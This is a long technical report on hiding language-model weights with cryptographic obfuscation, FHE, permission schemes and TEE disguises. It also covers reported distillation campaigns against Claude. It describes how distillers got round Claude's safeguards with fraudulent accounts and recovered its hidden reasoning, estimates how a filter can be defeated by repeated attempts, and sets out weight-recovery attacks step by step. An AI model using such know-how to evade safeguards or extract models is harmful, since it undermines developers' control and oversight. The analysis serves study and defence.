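The team estimates that the new method of entering the input is at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times as fast as the old one. Entering the input is only one step of the process, though, and now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated total time. The decryption that follows is still so slow that Suegami and colleagues describe iO as "far from practical". Buterin calls the running time "planetary" rather than galactic.

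A benchmark of one component gives a sense of the remaining computing time. The *MachinaIO* proposal cites a 2017 test in which evaluating a tree of NAND gates on 1,024 bits took 9,411 milliseconds, using the kind of encodings that Diamond iO uses. Such a tree has 1,023 gates, so each took about 9 milliseconds. At that speed, the 4 × 10¹² gates of the example model would take nearly 1,200 years. Graphics processors would be much faster, but Diamond iO also runs FHE inside the encodings, which turns each gate of the model into many.

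The construction is faster, but its security is less certain because it relies on two new assumptions. The first, evasive LWE, is roughly that the published matrices help an attacker only by letting them multiply encodings. The second, all-product LWE, is that the encodings of all 2^L inputs look random even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. In 2025 two groups published attacks on forms of evasive LWE. Suegami replied that an extra rounding step, or a fixed choice of one component, would prevent these attacks.

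Every lattice-based candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) relies on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false, according to *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025). The paper also shows that if the learning with errors (LWE) assumption holds, a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce random-looking outputs, is enough to obfuscate any other program.

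Cryptographers keep trying to build obfuscation from lattices because a quantum computer would break the constructions that rely on more conservative assumptions. At a workshop in July 2026, Yuval Ishai was fairly confident that obfuscation can survive quantum computers, but he said that "the jury's still out" on deriving it from assumptions that people trust (lakshmic5, 2026, *A Decade in Cryptography Research*).

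### Local mixing

Local mixing aims to hide a circuit's original structure by making many small random changes that never alter what the circuit computes. It uses no lattices and none of the algebra that the other two families depend on. In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues took the idea from statistical mechanics, where a gas that starts in one corner of a box spreads out until its arrangement no longer reveals where it began.

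The developer first makes the circuit reversible, so that it can also run backwards. An AND gate is unsuitable because it returns 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which input it received. Reversible gates lose no information, so the developer can replace one with any number of others that have the same combined effect. In an example from Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), a circuit that adds two-bit numbers goes from eight ordinary gates to 16 reversible ones on 14 wires, five of which hold intermediate results.

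Because the program is reversible, a user could run it backwards, or start the extra wires at values the developer never intended, and learn something from the output. The developer therefore adds more wires and gates meant to block both attacks. A computer then inserts junk gates, shuffles the circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a method for obfuscating random circuits of limited length can be extended to all circuits. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) describes the construction. The developer hides each gate in a random-looking circuit, joins the pieces and obfuscates the joints again. This step needs a separate pseudorandomness assumption, and the obfuscators for random circuits are only candidates. Nobody has shown that breaking one would require solving a standard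 hard problem.

People trust the hash functions that protect passwords because experts have tried to break them for decades and failed. Local mixing, which Buterin calls "a wild and risky bet", has no such history. The most similar earlier methods tried to hide keys inside ordinary software, and most of them failed.

### What people have built

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park of PSE, a research group of the Ethereum Foundation, published the first demonstration of their Machina iO project in May 2025. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a circuit with four input bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could try them all and write down every output.

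The demonstration also omitted much of the theoretical design. In the 2025 talk, Suegami said that it hid only a key inside the program rather than hiding the whole circuit, that the team could not prove one component secure, and that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic. The part that enters the input did follow the theoretical design exactly.

For 2026, the team aimed for at least 64 input bits. That threshold matters because 2⁶⁴ inputs are far too many to list. PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap scheduled the result for the third quarter, and in another version of the roadmap, an estimate of the hardware and time required would also meet the target. PSE had announced neither a result nor an estimate by August 2026, and there is no evidence that the team met the target by December. Earlier plans had also slipped. The 2025 schedule called for FHE inside the encodings by the end of October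 that year, but the 2026 roadmap still listed FHE multiplication as unfinished.

Even 64 bits of input would be far too few for a language model. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 17,000. The FHE shortcut doesn't solve the input length problem, because the obfuscated program has to read the proof. The *MachinaIO* proposal puts a lattice-based proof at more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits. It also says the security proof requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for an L-bit input. The team plans to ignore this requirement until it builds something for real use, reasoning that smaller parameters don't necessarily make an attack possible.

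Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) got further in *HardCODE* by allowing some hardware. They store a secret key in a tamper-proof module and scramble the circuit with the internal structure of PRESENT, a cipher for small devices. They used this method to obfuscate C-17, a standard test circuit with only six gates and five input bits, at what they call very small overheads, and they describe the result as the first practical demonstration of iO. The guarantee disappears if someone extracts the key from the module, so it isn't enough for a public download.

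### Why homomorphic encryption is not a substitute

FHE is much faster than obfuscation, but it isn't enough on its own. It hides data from the machine that does the calculating, and someone must hold the key that decrypts the output. Suppose a developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a hospital. The hospital can run the model, but the answer comes out encrypted. If the developer keeps the key, the hospital has to send every answer back for decryption, and the developer can read it. If the hospital gets the key, it can also decrypt the weights.

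FHE suits the opposite arrangement, in which the customer encrypts the prompt and the provider runs the model. The Belgian-American company Belfort released such a service, Bel-0, on 30 November 2026. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives the company's own figures. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on eight Nvidia B200 processors. It begins to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, more than 20 times the speed of the best academic prototypes. A 200-token summary would take under two minutes.

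Only the user holds the key, so neither Belfort nor the cloud company can read the prompt or the answer. This could remove much of the reason for a hospital worried about confidentiality to want a local model, and a developer could offer a closed model in the same way without releasing its weights. Encryption would not help where the network is unreliable or where rules forbid sending out even encrypted data. Bel-0 is a research preview, and Belfort recommends it only for test data. The company hopes that dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

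Bel-0 is also relevant to the shortcut to obfuscation, because it shows that running an 8-billion-parameter model under FHE no longer takes minutes per token. Hiding the weights as well would take more computation, since the computer would have to multiply pairs of encrypted numbers throughout. The proof and the obfuscated decryption are now the harder parts of the shortcut.

### Anthropic's lattice results

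On the day of Bel-0's release, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that speeds up calculation. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American post-quantum standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

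No source establishes whether the results affect obfuscation. Diamond iO looks the most exposed of the three families. Its security proof uses plain LWE, which has no such structure, but the team planned its implementation around ring-LWE, a faster, structured variant. If the attack extended to ring-LWE, the team might have to choose between speed and security against quantum computers. The attack would matter less for the conservative line, which a quantum computer would break anyway. Local mixing doesn't use lattices.

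Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reported in December that the Ethereum Foundation now considers the elliptic curve BN254 insecure, which raises a separate concern for the conservative line. BN254 supplies paired groups of the kind that the SXDH assumption is about. The theory doesn't require that curve, so the danger depends on whether the weakness extends to others.

### How fast could this improve?

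Optimists compare obfuscation with SNARKs, a type of cryptographic proof. In 2010 SNARKs were also possible in principle but too slow to use, and engineers have since made them practical. Buterin suggests that people and AI systems could likewise remove obfuscation's bottlenecks one by one, until running an obfuscated program takes a day on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for some uses, such as counting the votes in an election.

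The chip in the estimate performs about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. For it to produce one token a day from a fully obfuscated model, the computation per token would have to fall by a factor of about five trillion. With the FHE shortcut and a million-gate program, it would have to fall by a factor of about a million. Diamond iO improved one step by far more than either factor, so gains of this size are conceivable. But λ¹⁰ is a lower bound, the million gates are a guess, and a single slow step can cancel the gains everywhere else, as Diamond iO's decryption does now.

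The other hope is for better assumptions. At the July workshop, Amit Sahai, who co-wrote the 2020 proof, urged cryptographers to look beyond the traditional hard problems. Hash functions became trustworthy through three decades of attack and repair, and the developers of local mixing hope that AI can shorten that process to a few years. But AI also helps attackers, as Anthropic's quantum algorithm shows, and an AI developer, who can't recall a model after publishing it, would have to be persuaded by only a few years of failed attacks.

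## What could a user still do with a perfectly hidden model?

Suppose cryptographers found a way to turn a language model into a program that runs as fast as the original and reveals nothing beyond its answers. No method can do this for every program, but nobody has shown that it is impossible for a particular language model. A hospital that received such a program couldn't read the weights, but it could still copy the file and send it as many prompts as it liked, and nobody outside the hospital could see it doing either.

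Only one of the five protections, the one against recovering the weights, would be close to complete. The program would block direct fine-tuning because users couldn't find the weights to adjust them, but they could train a different model on its answers. Safeguards would be harder to remove, though an attacker would have unlimited time to get around them. Obfuscation alone wouldn't prevent unlicensed copying or unmonitored use.

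### Copies, counters and expiry dates

Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* treats copying as the one major thing obfuscation can't prevent. A sealed program therefore can't do anything "stateful", meaning anything that depends on a reliable memory of past events. Money is the standard example. If a digital coin existed only inside a sealed file, its owner could copy the file and spend the coin again from each copy.

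Many licence terms also need memory that the user can't reset. If the developer builds in a limit of 100 answers a day, the program has to store its count in a file, and the user can reset the count by restoring that morning's copy. If the licence ends in June, the user can set the computer's clock back to May. If the program runs only on a machine with a certain serial number, another machine can report the same number. One-time programs avoid the problem only by adding hardware that permanently discards a key.

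The developer also can't recall the model or force users to update it. A company that hosts its model can correct a fault for every customer overnight. If it distributes a sealed program instead, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. Some customers would welcome this. A hospital that has spent months testing one version may not want it to change.

### A permission for every answer

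Cheng and colleagues' proposal, OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal), deals with copying by requiring the owner's consent for each answer. Six of the paper's twelve contributors list an affiliation with the Sentient Foundation, which has an interest in the idea. In an earlier white paper, Cheng and colleagues propose a blockchain-based Sentient protocol that would record permissions, hold users' deposits and reward the people who build models.

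An ideal OML model works as follows:

1. The user computes h(x), a cryptographic commitment to the prompt x, and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, they use a secret key to sign h(x). The signature is the permission, p.
3. The user runs the local program on x and p. With a valid permission, the answer is almost the same as the original model's. Without one, it is useless.

Each permission works for only one prompt, so copying the program doesn't reduce the number of permissions a user needs. The owner can withdraw the model by refusing to sign more permissions. Flawless obfuscation would stop the user from finding and deleting the code that checks for a permission.

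The check would also have to be correct, because obfuscation preserves a program's mistakes. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) studied cryptographic functions built out of neural networks, which accept any number where an ordinary computer would accept only 0 or 1. By feeding in other numbers, they broke the natural neural versions of block ciphers, including full AES-128, on which the attack succeeded every time. They also found a provably secure way to build any cryptographic function into a network with little overhead. That method protects only against unexpected inputs, so obfuscation would still be needed to stop the user from cutting the check out.

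A user who must ask permission for every prompt still depends on the developer, which a local model was supposed to avoid. Under the white paper's scheme, users can send requests in batches, but only for prompts they already know. Each new message in a conversation changes the input, as does each step of an AI agent that reads a file and then decides what to do next, so each would need new permission from the owner. Cheng and colleagues describe distributed models as "independent of their creators", but if the owner goes bankrupt or stops answering, no new prompt will work. The commitment keeps the prompt private, which may be enough for a hospital but not for a ministry whose computers have no outside connection.

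Nobody can yet seal a model in this way, so Cheng and colleagues built a weaker system, OML 1.0, which detects violations afterwards but does not hide the weights. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to certain secret prompts, with a different set for each customer. A company that offers the model to the public agrees to report every use and puts down a deposit. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and send the secret prompts. If the secret response comes back and there is no record of the query, the company can lose its deposit.

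If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the chance that n inspections all miss this is (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that hides a tenth of its queries therefore has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 inspections undetected. In tests on a model with about 7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues embedded around 1,000 of these fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. When they embedded up to 2,000, about half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. Inspectors can only test a service they can reach, so the method is useful against a company that resells the model but not against a fraud ring that runs it in private.

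### Do the OML theorems prove what they promise?

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker gets permission for every one, records the answers in a table and uses the table instead of the model. If it is infinite, the attacker fits a new model to a growing set of answers. The new model's average error shrinks towards zero, provided the attacker searches a suitable family of models that includes the original.

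This proof is sound except for a technicality. The paper's formal test of a copy uses an input the attacker has never queried, and no such input remains once the table is complete. But the proof matters little in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The attack also uses only the program's inputs and outputs, so it would work just as well against a hosted model whose owner approves every request.

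Another theorem is much more important for a sealed model. It states that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is enough to build an OML scheme in which nobody can forge a permission or extract the model. The construction starts with the simple wrapper:

C(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x), and Noise(x) otherwise.

Here M is the original model, and Noise is any function that gives useless answers. The owner publishes iO(C).

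The claim about forgery is correct. The obfuscated program computes the same function as C, so a useful answer requires a valid signature, and anyone who can produce a valid signature for a new prompt has broken the signature scheme. The argument assumes some modest conditions, such as that Noise does not give good answers by luck and that different prompts do not share a commitment. It does not use the hiding property of iO.

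The argument about extraction has a gap. Cheng and colleagues imagine another circuit that computes the same function as C but thoroughly entangles the signature check with the model. By the definition of iO, nobody can distinguish the obfuscated versions of the two circuits, so a method that removes the check from one would also work on the other. They call this a contradiction, arguing that the entangled circuit has no separable check to remove.

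But this assumes what the proof is meant to show. If every equivalent circuit reveals the model even after obfuscation, the attack works on both and doesn't break iO. This could happen with the obfuscator described earlier that outputs the alphabetically first equivalent circuit, since that circuit might be a readable model with a removable check.

The argument supports only a relative guarantee. If obfuscating some equivalent circuit of the same size would protect the model, then obfuscating the simple wrapper protects it too. The ideal black box assumed in this section would give the claim stronger support, because a user without permissions would learn no more from the code than from noise.

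### How many answers are too many?

Even an ideal black box has to give answers to paying customers, who can use them to train a copy. The remaining OML theorem tries to say how many answers the owner can afford to approve. The attacker collects N answers to randomly chosen inputs and then picks, from a known family of functions, the one that fits them best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of this copy is at most ε, as long as

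N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here d is the family's pseudo-dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and C is a constant that the paper does not specify. The theorem assumes that outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the original model belongs to the family. Cheng and colleagues conclude that to prevent extraction, an owner must keep N below a limit of this form.

A small example shows the trouble with using the formula as a budget. Take a linear model with nine inputs, which has nine weights and a constant, so d = 10. Let C = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives

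N ≥ (10 + 3.0)/0.01 ≈ 1,300.

Ten well-chosen queries are enough to recover a linear model of this size exactly, yet the formula might lead an owner to think that selling 1,000 answers is safe. If the owner sets ε to 0.01 for more precision, the formula gives 130,000 answers, but ten are still enough.

The proof shows that a certain number of answers is enough for this attacker, so the owner should not approve that many. It does not show that a smaller number is safe. For that, Cheng and colleagues would have to prove that every efficient attacker needs more answers than that. The warning to owners is also less firm than it looks, because finding the best-fitting neural network can take an infeasible amount of computing, and the paper's definition of security only considers efficient attackers.

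The formula is even less informative for a large language model. If d is roughly the number of weights, the formula gives about 800 billion answers for an 8-billion-parameter model with ε = 0.1. Companies have worked hard to collect a tiny fraction of that number. The theorem assumes an attacker who picks inputs at random, uses no earlier training and tries to match the whole function, whereas a rival company begins with a capable model, chooses its prompts and wants only certain skills. The company also gets a long text from each query rather than a single number. And squared error is a poor measure of success if the company wants a model that writes working code, because two very different programs can both be correct.

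### What distillation has achieved

Distillation is the obvious way around a block on fine-tuning. A hospital that can't fine-tune a sealed model to write reports in its own style can collect a few thousand good answers from it, train an open-weight model on them, and then fine-tune that model as much as it likes. The technique is standard, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

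In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It has since made larger accusations, including some in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Lawfare and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* give Anthropic's figures for Alibaba.

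| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Lawfare |
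| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | The Jerusalem Post |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Anthropic |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Anthropic |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the counts may include some of the same traffic.

According to Anthropic, the companies did more than copy Claude's answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to guide another model's training. Zhipu used Claude to filter training data and to write practice tasks with solutions, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software environments developers had been working in. A user could do all of this with a sealed local model too.

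These figures measure traffic, but the amount of ability that passed from one model to another is much harder to measure. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. Their joint advisory of September 2026 described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It says distillation made their development significantly faster and cheaper, but its summary gives no figure for either saving.

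Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of AI chips to China.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's February disclosure by estimating that the companies had taken 150 to 400 billion tokens, but cautioned that gains from such data are hard to realise. The companies evidently thought the data valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only five points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the July index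 mentioned earlier. Effective distillation could explain that small gap, but so could Zhipu's own skill at training models. Separating the two would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and none of these disclosures includes such a comparison.

The price is also uncertain. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. The companies may have paid less, because the agencies say they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The answers probably still cost far less than developing a frontier model from scratch.

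With a sealed local copy, a distiller would need no accounts and would pay only for computing. A server that produces 2,000 tokens per second by handling many conversations at once would take 2.4 years to produce 150 billion tokens. But the distiller could copy the same licensed file to a hundred such servers and finish in about nine days.

### Which defences could go inside the program?

Hosted models have become harder to distil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer. Distillers value this text because it shows another model how to reach an answer.

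A developer could build some of these defences into a sealed program, but others depend on a server that keeps a record of earlier requests or identifies who sent them.

| Defence on a hosted model | In a sealed program that runs offline |
|---|---|
| Block a harmful request or answer | Possible |
| Show a summary instead of the full reasoning | Possible |
| Stop users from editing the conversation that precedes the hidden reasoning | Possible, with a secret key inside the program |
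| Detect a pattern across thousands of requests | Impossible, because the user can erase the program's memory |
| Check a user's identity or ban an account | Impossible, because there is no account |
| Correct a weakness after release | Possible only for users who install the new version |

Detecting patterns matters because a distiller's prompts often look innocent individually. Anthropic's example is a request for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

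The developer would also have to foresee every weakness before release. Anthropic encrypted Claude's reasoning and showed users only a summary, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text. Anthropic then introduced new defences. If the two companies had found the same weakness in a sealed program, they could have used it for as long as they kept the file.

### Can a sealed filter hold?

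A sealed program's clearest advantage over open weights is in its safeguards. A developer who hosts a model can filter both prompts and answers, but someone who downloads open weights can run the model without those filters. A sealed program combines the filters and the model in a single piece of code, and the user can't find the boundary between them. The user also can't fine-tune away the model's trained refusals or study how the filters work to see what they miss. Safeguards that developers train into open weights to resist removal have to survive all of these attacks.

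Some evidence suggests that strong safeguards deter even well-funded attackers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up after safeguards weakened its attacks. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. But Fable's filters worked alongside account bans and monitoring, so this case doesn't show how well the filters would work alone.

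If a filter is the only safeguard, an attacker can keep trying to get past it indefinitely. Suppose it lets through one harmful request in a million, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries once per second has a 63% chance of succeeding within about 12 days. If a hosted service bans each account after 50 attempts, an account's chance of succeeding is only 0.005%.

Hosting does not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic found one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and 50 attempts per account would also give an attacker a million tries. But the provider may notice the attack and repair the filter before an attempt succeeds. The developer of a sealed program may never learn that an attack succeeded, and the attacker can share the working prompt with everyone who has the same version.

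Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, which makes the estimate too optimistic for the developer. But a filter may be completely reliable against some kinds of request, and in that case the estimate is too pessimistic. An experiment with a sealed filter would help settle the matter, but nobody can yet seal a language model.

An attacker who can't get past the filter could also distil the model's permitted skills into another model. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack the original's safeguards. A good filter would keep dangerous answers out of the training data, so the new model would not learn them directly. But it could still become better at programming or scientific reasoning, and its owner could then fine-tune it on dangerous material from elsewhere.

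The developer could try to restore some oversight by having the sealed program keep an encrypted record of every prompt for later inspection, but an offline user could delete the record. To prevent this, the program could refuse to answer each prompt until the developer had signed a receipt for that prompt's record. The user would then need a connection for every prompt, as with OML. The developer would also be able to read the prompts, which is what the hospital wanted to avoid.

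## Have the faster ways of disguising weights held up?

Instead of waiting for provable obfuscation, engineers have published many faster disguises that run at tolerable speeds. Other researchers have broken several of the best-known ones within a year or two of publication. Some disguises work on any computer, while others need a small TEE in the device.

### What counts as a break

Yang and colleagues set three tests: weight recovery, efficient inference and indistinguishability. A scheme that withstands either of the last two also withstands weight recovery.

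For efficient inference, this holds only if recovering the weights and running them once takes less time than running the disguised model once. A five-minute attack would fail that condition for a short answer, although an attacker who wants thousands of answers needs to recover the weights only once.

The indistinguishability test is too strict for almost any useful disguise. The attacker has both candidate models and the disguised one, so they can give all three the same prompt and see which candidate's answer matches the disguised model's. Two separately trained models will give different answers to some prompts, and a disguise that preserves a model's outputs preserves those differences. The test makes sense only if the attacker has too little computing power for this comparison. Indistinguishability obfuscation avoids the problem because its test compares only programs that give identical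 outputs.

Weight recovery is the most useful of the three tests in practice because a scheme that fails it clearly does not protect the weights, although passing it proves little.

### TaylorMLP

TaylorMLP, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Taylor Unswift*, needs no special hardware. It disguises two parts of a model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, a list of numbers b and a matrix W. Such a layer multiplies its input by another matrix, adds b, applies a curved "activation function" and multiplies the result by W.

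It does so with a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by a sum of powers. The developer picks a typical point z₀ and publishes these coefficients in place of b and W:

Θₙ = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!, for n = 0, 1, …, N.

Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative of the activation function, and the multiplication works entry by entry. The user adds up the powers and gets almost the same output as the original layer.

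Each extra term takes more computing, so the developer can choose how slow to make the public version. With N = 4, Llama-3-8B took 4.3 times as long per token and matched the original's average accuracy on four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the usual slowdown as four- to eightfold, though with N = 8 Llama-3-8B took over ten times as long. They intended the slow version as a kind of free trial. A hospital could test it on private records before asking for the real weights. The delay would inconvenience a fraud ring, but a ring with ten times the hardware could make up for it.

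An attacker can work back from the coefficients to the hidden weights without relearning them from data. Yang and colleagues noticed that coefficients of different orders contain the same weight, so dividing one by another cancels it out. Wang and colleagues had believed that nobody could recover the weights. They tested this by trying to relearn them from task data, and the resulting version of Mistral-7B averaged 8% on the benchmarks, against 46% for the original.

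Suppose the activation function is u³, the secret weight is w = 2, and the secret value of z₀ + b is u = 5. The developer publishes two coefficients:

- First order: w × 3u² = 2 × 75 = 150.
- Second order: w × 6u / 2 = 2 × 15 = 30.

Someone who sees only these two numbers can divide 150 by 30 to get u, which is 5. Then 3u² is 75, and dividing 150 by 75 gives the weight, 2. Since z₀ is public, they can also find b.

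Real activation functions require a numerical solver, but the principle is the same. Yang and colleagues recovered all 1.44 billion protected parameters of Llama2-7B, each to within 1%, in 319 seconds on an ordinary 20-core machine without a graphics processor. They estimated the cost at about $0.13. In another family of models, rounding errors left up to 0.24% of the protected weights unrecovered. TaylorMLP publishes the rest of each model unchanged, so those weights needed no recovery.

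Even an attacker who only wanted the speed would save about 0.3 seconds per token, making up for the 319 seconds the attack took after about a thousand tokens. A developer who had released a model this way could not have fixed this by switching to a better disguise, because the old file would still be in circulation.

### Mask, offload, restore

Partial shielding uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that can keep secrets from the device's owner. The TEE holds a few small secrets and leaves the large multiplications to an unprotected GPU, which receives only disguised weights. The whole model usually can't go inside a phone's TEE, which often has only 16 to 64 megabytes of memory, while a single matrix in LLaMA-3 8B takes up 112 megabytes. Confidential GPUs can protect a whole model, but ordinary phones and laptops don't have them.

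If the disguise can't be undone, the file is useless on a machine whose TEE lacks the keys. Partial shielding can therefore also prevent unlicensed copying, which software obfuscation alone can't do.

TransLinkGuard, a system that Saini and colleagues analysed, works roughly as follows. Suppose a layer should multiply the input x = (3, 1) by a matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (1, 4). The correct answer is xW = (7, 4). Before installing the model, the developer swaps the rows, so the GPU holds W′ with rows (1, 4) and (2, 0). Only the TEE stores the original order.

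1. **Mask.** The TEE adds a secret random m = (5, 2) to the input, which gives (8, 3). It then swaps the two entries to match W′, which gives (3, 8).
2. **Offload.** The GPU computes (3, 8)W′ = (19, 12).
3. **Restore.** The TEE subtracts the effect of the mask, mW = (12, 8), and gets (7, 4).

Without the mask, the owner would see (3, 1) enter the TEE and (1, 3) come out, which would reveal the swap. A real matrix has thousands of rows, so there are too many possible orders to guess the right one.

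But the TEE needs mW, and to calculate it, the TEE must multiply (5, 2) by the full matrix, which is the work it was supposed to hand over. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that disguising the weights with a random matrix R leads to the same problem. The GPU would compute x(W + R), and the TEE would have to subtract xR, which takes as much work to compute as xW.

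Saini and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to begin answering a 128-token prompt with a fresh mask each time, compared with 3.6 seconds with masks mixed from a small stored set.

A device could also prepare fresh masks while idle. On the team's server, the TEE needed about 70 milliseconds per layer, or 2.2 seconds for all 32 layers. At that rate, eight hours of overnight preparation would cover about 13,000 tokens of prompts and answers. That might be enough for one person's laptop but not for a hospital. Most designers have instead reused masks or given them a simple pattern that the TEE can undo quickly.

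### What reused masks reveal

In the system that Saini and colleagues attacked, the TEE stores ten masks along with their effects and mixes them in new random proportions for every request. This cuts the memory needed for one layer from 224 megabytes to 0.7.

The mixtures look random, but they are all combinations of the same ten directions, out of 14,336 in that layer. This is like hiding a ship's position by moving it a random distance north or south on the map. Anyone who knows the method can still read off the exact longitude.

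The device's owner controls everything outside the TEE, so they can send it an input of all zeros and get back only the mask. Slightly more than ten such samples reveal all ten directions. The owner can then filter the masks out of later outputs and see where the TEE moves each entry.

Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. At that speed, recovering all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take around three and a half hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the shielded version that paying customers would use.

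Storing more masks only lengthens the attack in proportion to their number, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 per layer. Choosing a random subset of the stored masks for each request didn't help either.

Saini and colleagues also defeated the kind of check a TEE could use to verify the GPU's work and refuse made-up inputs. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, check the GPU by hiding test questions with known answers among the real data. The TEE makes these questions, too, by mixing items from a small stored set, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

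The team ran its attacks on simulations, not on commercial products. It also assumed that a system like TransLinkGuard would reuse masks, because fresh ones were too slow. A version with fresh masks would withstand this particular attack.

### What patterned masks reveal

Zhou and colleagues found that many designs disguise the weights with some combination of four simple changes. The TEE can undo each change with little computation, but each leaves some information about the weights visible.

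| Change to the weights | Example | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a small share of the entries | NNSplitter | All the other entries |
| Add a mask built from a few directions | LoRO | Whatever lies at right angles to those directions |
| Reorder the columns | TransLinkGuard | The columns themselves |
| Rescale the columns | TSQP | The direction of each column |

The information left after disguising the weights is most useful to an attacker when the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so each secret column points in almost the same direction as its public counterpart. Scaling a column doesn't hide this similarity, because multiplying (2, 1) by 3 gives (6, 3), which is longer but points the same way. *Game of Arrows* (2025) used these directions to match the columns of disguised models to public ones, and showed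 that five popular designs were vulnerable.

The same paper proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column. This changes each column's direction, and the TEE needs only one small extra calculation to correct the result.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak about a year after it appeared. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, they observed that the mask pushes every column along the same line, which can be found from all the columns together but not from any one alone. They estimated the line, removed it and matched what was left to the public model. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

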